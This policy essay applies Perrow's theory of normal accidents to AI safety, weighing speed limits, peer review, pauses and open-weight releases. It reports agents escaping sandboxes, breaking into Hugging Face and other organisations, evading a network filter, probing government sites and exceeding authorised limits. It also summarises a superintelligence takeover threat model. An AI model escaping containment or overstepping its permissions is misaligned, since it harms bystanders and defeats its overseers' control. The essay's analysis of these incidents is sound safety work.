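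Perrow thought that most accidents were component failures, so accidents caused by known faults don't refute his theory. They are a reason to check for ignored warnings before calling an accident "normal". *Machine Failing* recommends earlier and more frequent feedback from users. This would probably help AI companies less than military contractors, because AI companies already update their products constantly. Their problem in 2026 was closer to the one at Dhahran, where people had the warning but didn't give it priority.

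### How air traffic control moved

Perrow thought better organisation and technical fixes had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues explain how this works. Controllers divide the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another, and follow set procedures when they pass a plane from one to the next. Different kinds of aircraft fly in separate parts of the airspace. Large gaps between planes give a controller time to correct a mistake before it matters. Some tight coupling remains, because planes can't wait in the air for long.

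AI companies could copy some of these practices from air traffic control. Each agent could have its own workspace and credentials, as each controller has a sector. Agents could hand over work in a fixed format with the evidence attached, instead of in a loose summary. A limit on actions per minute would serve the same purpose as the gaps between planes.

The air traffic precedent also shows that such changes have drawbacks. Keeping planes further apart reduces how many can fly, and Leveson and colleagues warned that the lack of change in air traffic control was leading towards gridlock. Added safeguards can also conflict. Planes carry a device that tells pilots how to avoid nearby traffic, and Kroll and colleagues mention a mid-air collision that raised the question of whether pilots must obey the device or may follow a controller instead. The precedent is also an imperfect guide to AI, because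 planes don't look for gaps in the rules the way OpenAI's agents did.

### What each measure would change

The measures that AI companies most often discuss do different things to a system's place on the chart.

| Measure | Effect on the chart | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed limits**, such as 50 refunds an hour | Looser coupling | Customers wait longer, especially on busy days |
| **Less autonomy**, such as no payments above £100 | Looser coupling, and fewer interactions if the agent also loses tools | Staff do more of the work |
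| **Separate workspaces and credentials** | Fewer hidden interactions | More setting up, and agents repeat one another's work |
| **Reversible actions**, such as payments held overnight | Looser coupling | Delays, storage and regular practice at undoing things |
| **Staged release**, starting with 1 per cent of users | Looser coupling during the release, little change afterwards | Everyone else waits, including for fixes |
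| **A different model for checking** | Fewer shared errors, but one more part to interact | A second supplier and twice the testing |

Limiting an AI system's speed and making its actions reversible are the safest choices, because they help even when nobody understands the fault. Limiting its autonomy depends more on people, who review requests less carefully when nearly all of them are fine.

Staged release catches common faults well but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 conversations. Someone also has to recognise the fault when it appears, and OpenAI's small trial of the faulty GPT-4o update still produced good ratings.

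Using a different model for checking is the hardest measure to judge because it reduces one source of complexity and adds another. A company therefore needs to test how often the two models make the same mistakes. Kroll and colleagues warn against delegating safety to such checking models, because a system can fail even when each of its parts passes its own tests.

### Copying the nuclear industry's peer review

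After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies realised that one firm's accident could destroy public confidence in all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. In September 2026 the policy professor David Victor proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies do the same. Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, so he has some stake in its reputation.

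Victor distinguishes learning about new risks, which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does, from imposing rules and penalties, which governments do. Under his proposal, the leading AI companies would form a small group in the United States and review one another, and other companies would join later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to place evaluators inside companies. Victor thinks they would do a similar job but lack the necessary independence. He also expects that few companies will want to lend out their best engineers or show their secrets to competitors.

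In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj suggests that companies evaluate one another's models before release and agree on capabilities that none of them will deploy. Elon Musk has also suggested peer review before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on one in American finance. Bhardwaj concedes that such a group could become a cartel or a public-relations exercise, and wants independent audits and a government that can enforce the rules.

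INPO now shows how fragile a voluntary system can be. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining, and that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The head of the NRC, the official regulator, says INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be why they work, and also why young companies in a hurry would rather avoid them. Many AI companies are also young and in a hurry, so they may resist similar inspections.

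Peer review would do little by itself to move an AI system on Perrow's chart. It could help companies learn from small errors, which matters most when one company already knows about a danger that another is about to face. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and reports from air traffic control. According to *Normal Accidents*, United Airlines had already warned its pilots about that hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but TWA had no such scheme.

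The United States set up a national scheme for reporting aviation mistakes the following year. An earlier attempt by the aviation regulator had failed because pilots and controllers didn't support it, so NASA supervised the new scheme, and people who reported mistakes had immunity in all but extreme cases. It soon received more than 4,000 reports a year, and Perrow wanted the same for nuclear power and shipping. An equivalent for AI would let a company whose agents had escaped through a software server warn other companies within days. It would also have to keep the details from anyone who wanted to misuse them.

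## Whether Perrow's advice to abandon applies to AI

Perrow never advised abandoning every technology in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart. For policy he drew a second chart, described in the Ohio University *Book Review*. One axis shows a technology's "net catastrophic potential", which counts component-failure accidents as well as system accidents, and the other shows what the alternatives would cost. Curves across the chart separate technologies into three groups.

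| Group | Perrow's reason | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Abandon** | Very high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| **Restrict** | Somewhat less danger, costlier alternatives, or benefits that justify some risk | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| **Tolerate and improve** | Low danger, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety |

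Showing that an AI system is complex and tightly coupled is not enough to put it in Perrow's "abandon" group. He would have kept chemical plants, which are next to nuclear plants on the first chart, and he wanted to restrict some marine transport even though it is on the linear side. A critic also has to show how much harm the system's worst accident could do and how much it would cost to do without the system.

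According to passages quoted in a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, Perrow left out operators when he judged harm, counted more than 100 deaths among passengers as a catastrophe, and worried most about bystanders and future generations. He thought accidents with nuclear power, nuclear weapons or altered DNA could harm thousands or millions of them, while chemical plants and ships would normally harm hundreds. He was vaguer about what would be lost by giving up a technology, and admitted that his balancing was "impressionistic". For example, placing nuclear weapons in the "abandon" group assumes that a country would lose little by giving them up as a deterrent, which most nuclear-armed governments would deny.

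Perrow's position on nuclear power softened and then hardened again. In *Accidents, Normal*, he thought engineers might in time make the plants highly reliable. He also suggested milder measures, such as making owners pay the full cost of accidents and moving pools of spent fuel off the top of reactors, where a power failure could trigger an accident. Ten years later, a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) concluded that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

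In that essay Perrow also blamed failed regulation, ignored warnings and commonplace human error, so his case for abandoning a technology did not depend on system accidents alone. By the same reasoning, if people predictably fail to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, an AI developer can't dismiss such an accident just because someone could have prevented it.

### The harm done by substitutes

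A region that closes a nuclear plant still needs electricity, and the replacement may be more deadly. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 2.8 from gas, 0.04 from wind, 0.03 from nuclear power and 0.02 from solar. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. The coal figure relies on an older study of Europe, so it is only a rough guide to other places.

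American reactors produce roughly 800 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. On these figures, generating that much from coal would kill nearly 20,000 people a year, compared with about 24 from nuclear power. Coal would be safer only if nuclear accidents killed an average of about 20,000 people a year.

Perrow answered this kind of comparison in *Normal Accidents*. He accepted that a person who is good with numbers would add up the deaths per megawatt to date, but he wanted to know about the deaths a rare but conceivable catastrophe might cause, whole communities dying together, and land that might stay contaminated for generations. He wrote that an expert solves problems faster than others but "runs a higher risk than others of posing the wrong problem".

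Perrow was right that past deaths can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But coal smoke does kill people, and he set those deaths aside because his definition of an accident excluded "run of the mill pollution". The Columbia review called this a serious weakness in 1985.

Perrow's better reply is to propose replacing reactors with solar power or safe coal-fired plants, though he conceded that the economic disruption would be "serious". On today's figures, replacing reactors with coal would cause many more deaths, while replacing them with solar panels would cause no extra deaths but would cost money for storage and for power on winter nights. Whether to abandon a technology, including AI, therefore depends heavily on what people would use instead.

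### Chat products, agents and training

| | Who could be harmed in the worst accident | What it would cost to do without | Perrow's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat products** | Mostly users | Moderate, since people can go back to search engines, books and colleagues | Tolerate and improve |
| **Agents with network access** | Bystanders as well as users | Low for unsupervised access, higher for agents altogether | Restrict |
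| **Training more capable models** | Disputed: perhaps no more people than today, perhaps everyone | Disputed: future benefits, though today's models would remain | Any of the three |

The placement of chat products is the easiest to defend. A wrong answer about a kettle harms one customer, who usually has time to check it. The case of the Chinese ship was an exception because the military was about to board the ship based on a chatbot's answer. Restricting that use would sacrifice much less than abandoning chatbots.

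Perrow's method makes it easy to overlook harm that is spread across many people, such as the harm from coal smoke. An update that makes a chatbot flatter 500 million people might do each of them a little harm, and a few of them serious harm, without causing a catastrophe by his definition.

For agents, people tend to overstate the drawbacks of the alternative. The shop could keep its agent and remove only the unsupervised access, which might cause some delay and take a few hours of staff time.

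Network access also exposes people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander to OpenAI's evaluation. Perrow distinguished between risks that people take for themselves, such as skiing, and risks that firms impose on them for profit. A few uses may belong in the "abandon" group, such as an agent that could launch weapons without a human decision. Its catastrophic potential is enormous, and officers can already do the job.

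Training is harder to place because nobody knows how much harm the next generation of models could do. If a new model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths, more than almost any benefit could justify. If the chance were 1 in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, fewer than many ordinary industries cause. Researchers currently have no experiment that can distinguish between these two estimates.

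A record without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When Three Mile Island failed, the world had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors of that size. Even if each reactor had an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, the probability of 35 reactor-years without one would be about 5 per cent (0.92³⁵), so that record could not rule out a risk that high. AI developers replace their best models every few months, so they have even less experience of each one.

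Expert estimates can also be badly wrong, often in ways that suit the people who make them. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers who worked on it said 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Pessimistic forecasts are hard to check too. In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated at least a 50 per cent chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005. No such accident happened in the United States, but that doesn't prove the estimate was wrong.

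Perrow also argued that public fear, even when mistaken, is real and a reason to avoid a technology. This seems too strong, because anyone who could frighten enough people could then stop any technology. Perrow himself later warned that risky systems easily stir up unwarranted fears. His more useful point is that Three Mile Island gave ordinary people a reason to doubt the experts. If experts call an accident nearly impossible and it happens anyway, it may be the first of many.

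### Whether to continue, and on what terms

Bianchi and colleagues write that "abandoning AI is not an option" because hopes for a better future usually invoke better AI, and because the technology is too entangled with future economic developments to stop. This is a claim about the cost of alternatives, which they don't estimate. They also report only two of Perrow's groups, technologies to abandon and technologies to redesign. Omitting his "restrict" group makes the choice look starker than he made it.

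Perrow thought people who made such claims of inevitability were mistaking a decision for a fact. He closes *Normal Accidents* by describing risky technologies as systems that elites have built and can therefore change or abandon. He also answered the argument that a country has to keep up with its rivals. When American investors in the 1980s wanted looser safety rules for genetic engineering to beat Japan, Perrow replied that the public would get the same benefits whichever country's firms sold the products.

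A country can stop developing a new medicine on its own and still benefit if another country invents it. Stopping alone works less well for AI, partly because governments want it for military purposes. A careful country that stops also gains little protection if a careless one continues and has an accident that harms everyone. People who want to stop AI development therefore usually propose an international agreement.

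The best-known proposal is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at an AI-risk nonprofit. They argue that developers train models but can't choose what the models end up pursuing, and that a system much more capable than people would pursue its own ends and kill everyone in the process. They want a treaty to stop anyone from building such a system, with international monitoring of the chips that large training runs need. Under their proposal, people could keep using today's chatbots.

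In Perrow's terms, they put the training of ever more capable models in the "abandon" group because they think its catastrophic potential is as high as it could be. If they are right, almost any sacrifice to stop it would be justified. But the argument depends on several things nobody has observed, including how capable a model can become and whether it would resist correction. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence that such behaviour would lead to human extinction.

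FAI, by contrast, thinks society should make use of accidents while they do little damage. Its example is the Morris worm of November 1988. Administrators at several universities and a NASA centre, mostly strangers to one another, analysed the worm overnight. Officials met five days later to discuss what had gone wrong, and within about five weeks Carnegie Mellon University had announced a permanent response team, CERT, which began with four part-time workers.

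FAI admits that the rest took much longer. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no such team, and an international network was not in place until about 2005. The hardest part was getting people in different organisations to trust one another with information. FAI calls an accident like the OpenAI one a gift because investigators can read the agents' messages, whereas a hostile attacker would explain nothing. It fears that banning whole categories of experiment would slow progress without making anyone safer.

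An accident that does little harm can lead to lasting improvements, as the Morris worm did, but not reliably. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May and June 2026, with almost no harm to anyone outside the company, and the July attack still happened. The approach also works only if the next accident does little harm, which Soares and Yudkowsky dispute. FAI is wrong to suggest that Perrow never considered accepting accidents when redesign would cost more, since his "tolerate and improve" group is for such cases.

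Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would focus mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread over decades. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be this kind of technology.

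A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), applies this to deliberate misuse. When worms and viruses spread on the early internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people who reported flaws, and tested software automatically. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, because an attacker has to obtain materials even with a chatbot's help.

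Such measures lower the catastrophic potential of AI without changing the AI itself, so tolerating AI becomes easier to justify. They help most against harms that people can identify in advance and would help less with an accident inside a developer's training run. The two authors also concede that governments have been slow to pay for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a ban could last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Their argument is convincing for the use of existing models, which can run on fairly modest equipment, but less so for training at the frontier, which needs huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies make. They point out that a cheaper way of training models would remove even that bottleneck.

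The disagreement is about what more capable models will be like, so better safety engineering alone probably can't settle it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay and disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control it without first giving it the right goals, and that "speculative" risks deserve less attention. Someone who accepts all six claims will probably find restriction sufficient, while someone who rejects them has a reason to consider abandoning further training.

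### What developers did in 2026

Developers stopped some of their work several times in 2026, usually after something went wrong. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

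In late September OpenAI paused much more: training, testing and all tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India (2026) linked the pause to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, while Associated Press (2026) linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

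In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. In August, however, it stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, after its own models had broken into other organisations.

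On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Ten days later it released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, which shows how little his call had changed by then. The release isn't necessarily hypocritical, since Amodei had asked for a common pace and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals.

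Nearly all of this belongs in Perrow's "restrict" group. The pauses covered particular kinds of work and ended, or were meant to end, when the company was satisfied with its own safeguards. Dropping the pledge moved Anthropic towards "tolerate and improve". The shelved release comes closest to abandonment, but it applied to only one model. A company can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. On 6 October, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web (2026).

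DNA research is a useful comparison because Perrow put it in the same group and its scientists had also stopped voluntarily. In the early 1970s the microbiologist Robert Pollack learned of a planned gene-splicing experiment and called the biochemist Paul Berg to warn that the result might infect people. Berg was angry at first but became concerned, and in 1974 he and other leading biologists publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. An international conference at Asilomar, California, discussed the risks in February 1975, and most of the work resumed under safety rules.

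The biologists asked their whole field to stop together before any accident had happened. The AI companies mostly paused after accidents, one at a time, and each decided for itself when to resume. The biologists also had less money at stake in 1974.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord fits Perrow's "tolerate and improve" category better than "restrict", because the companies agreed to manage their work more carefully but did not agree to stop any of it.

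### Models that nobody can recall

The owner of a nuclear plant can shut it down, remove the fuel and eventually take the building apart. The radioactive waste remains, but the plant can no longer melt down. A company that rents out a model over the internet can likewise withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for 19 days.

Nobody can follow Perrow's advice to abandon a system if it is an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Its maker can delete the original, websites can stop offering it and a government can ban it, but the existing copies will still run, some in other countries and some on computers with no internet connection. Officials could discourage businesses from using the model openly, which would reduce ordinary accidents but have the least effect on people who intend to do harm.

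The closest case in Perrow's book to releasing a model's weights is releasing a new organism. He objected to the idea that society must "create and loose upon the earth" bacteria that eat oil spills, because people know little about how such an organism will behave in a new environment. Weights don't reproduce on their own, but people copy them, retrain them and connect them to new tools. A model that was harmless at release may be more dangerous a year later as part of a better agent. It may also matter less by then if defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

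The decision to abandon an open-weight model has to come before its release. Even then, abandoning it may only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so if one company withholds such a capability, another may soon publish it. A few months can still be valuable if hospitals and software makers use them to repair their systems.

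Releasing weights also has benefits. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, relied on an open-weight model after the July attack, and a rule against all open releases would have taken that option away. A rule that held back only models that tested above some level of danger would fit Perrow's "restrict" group, though its value would depend on how well the tests worked.
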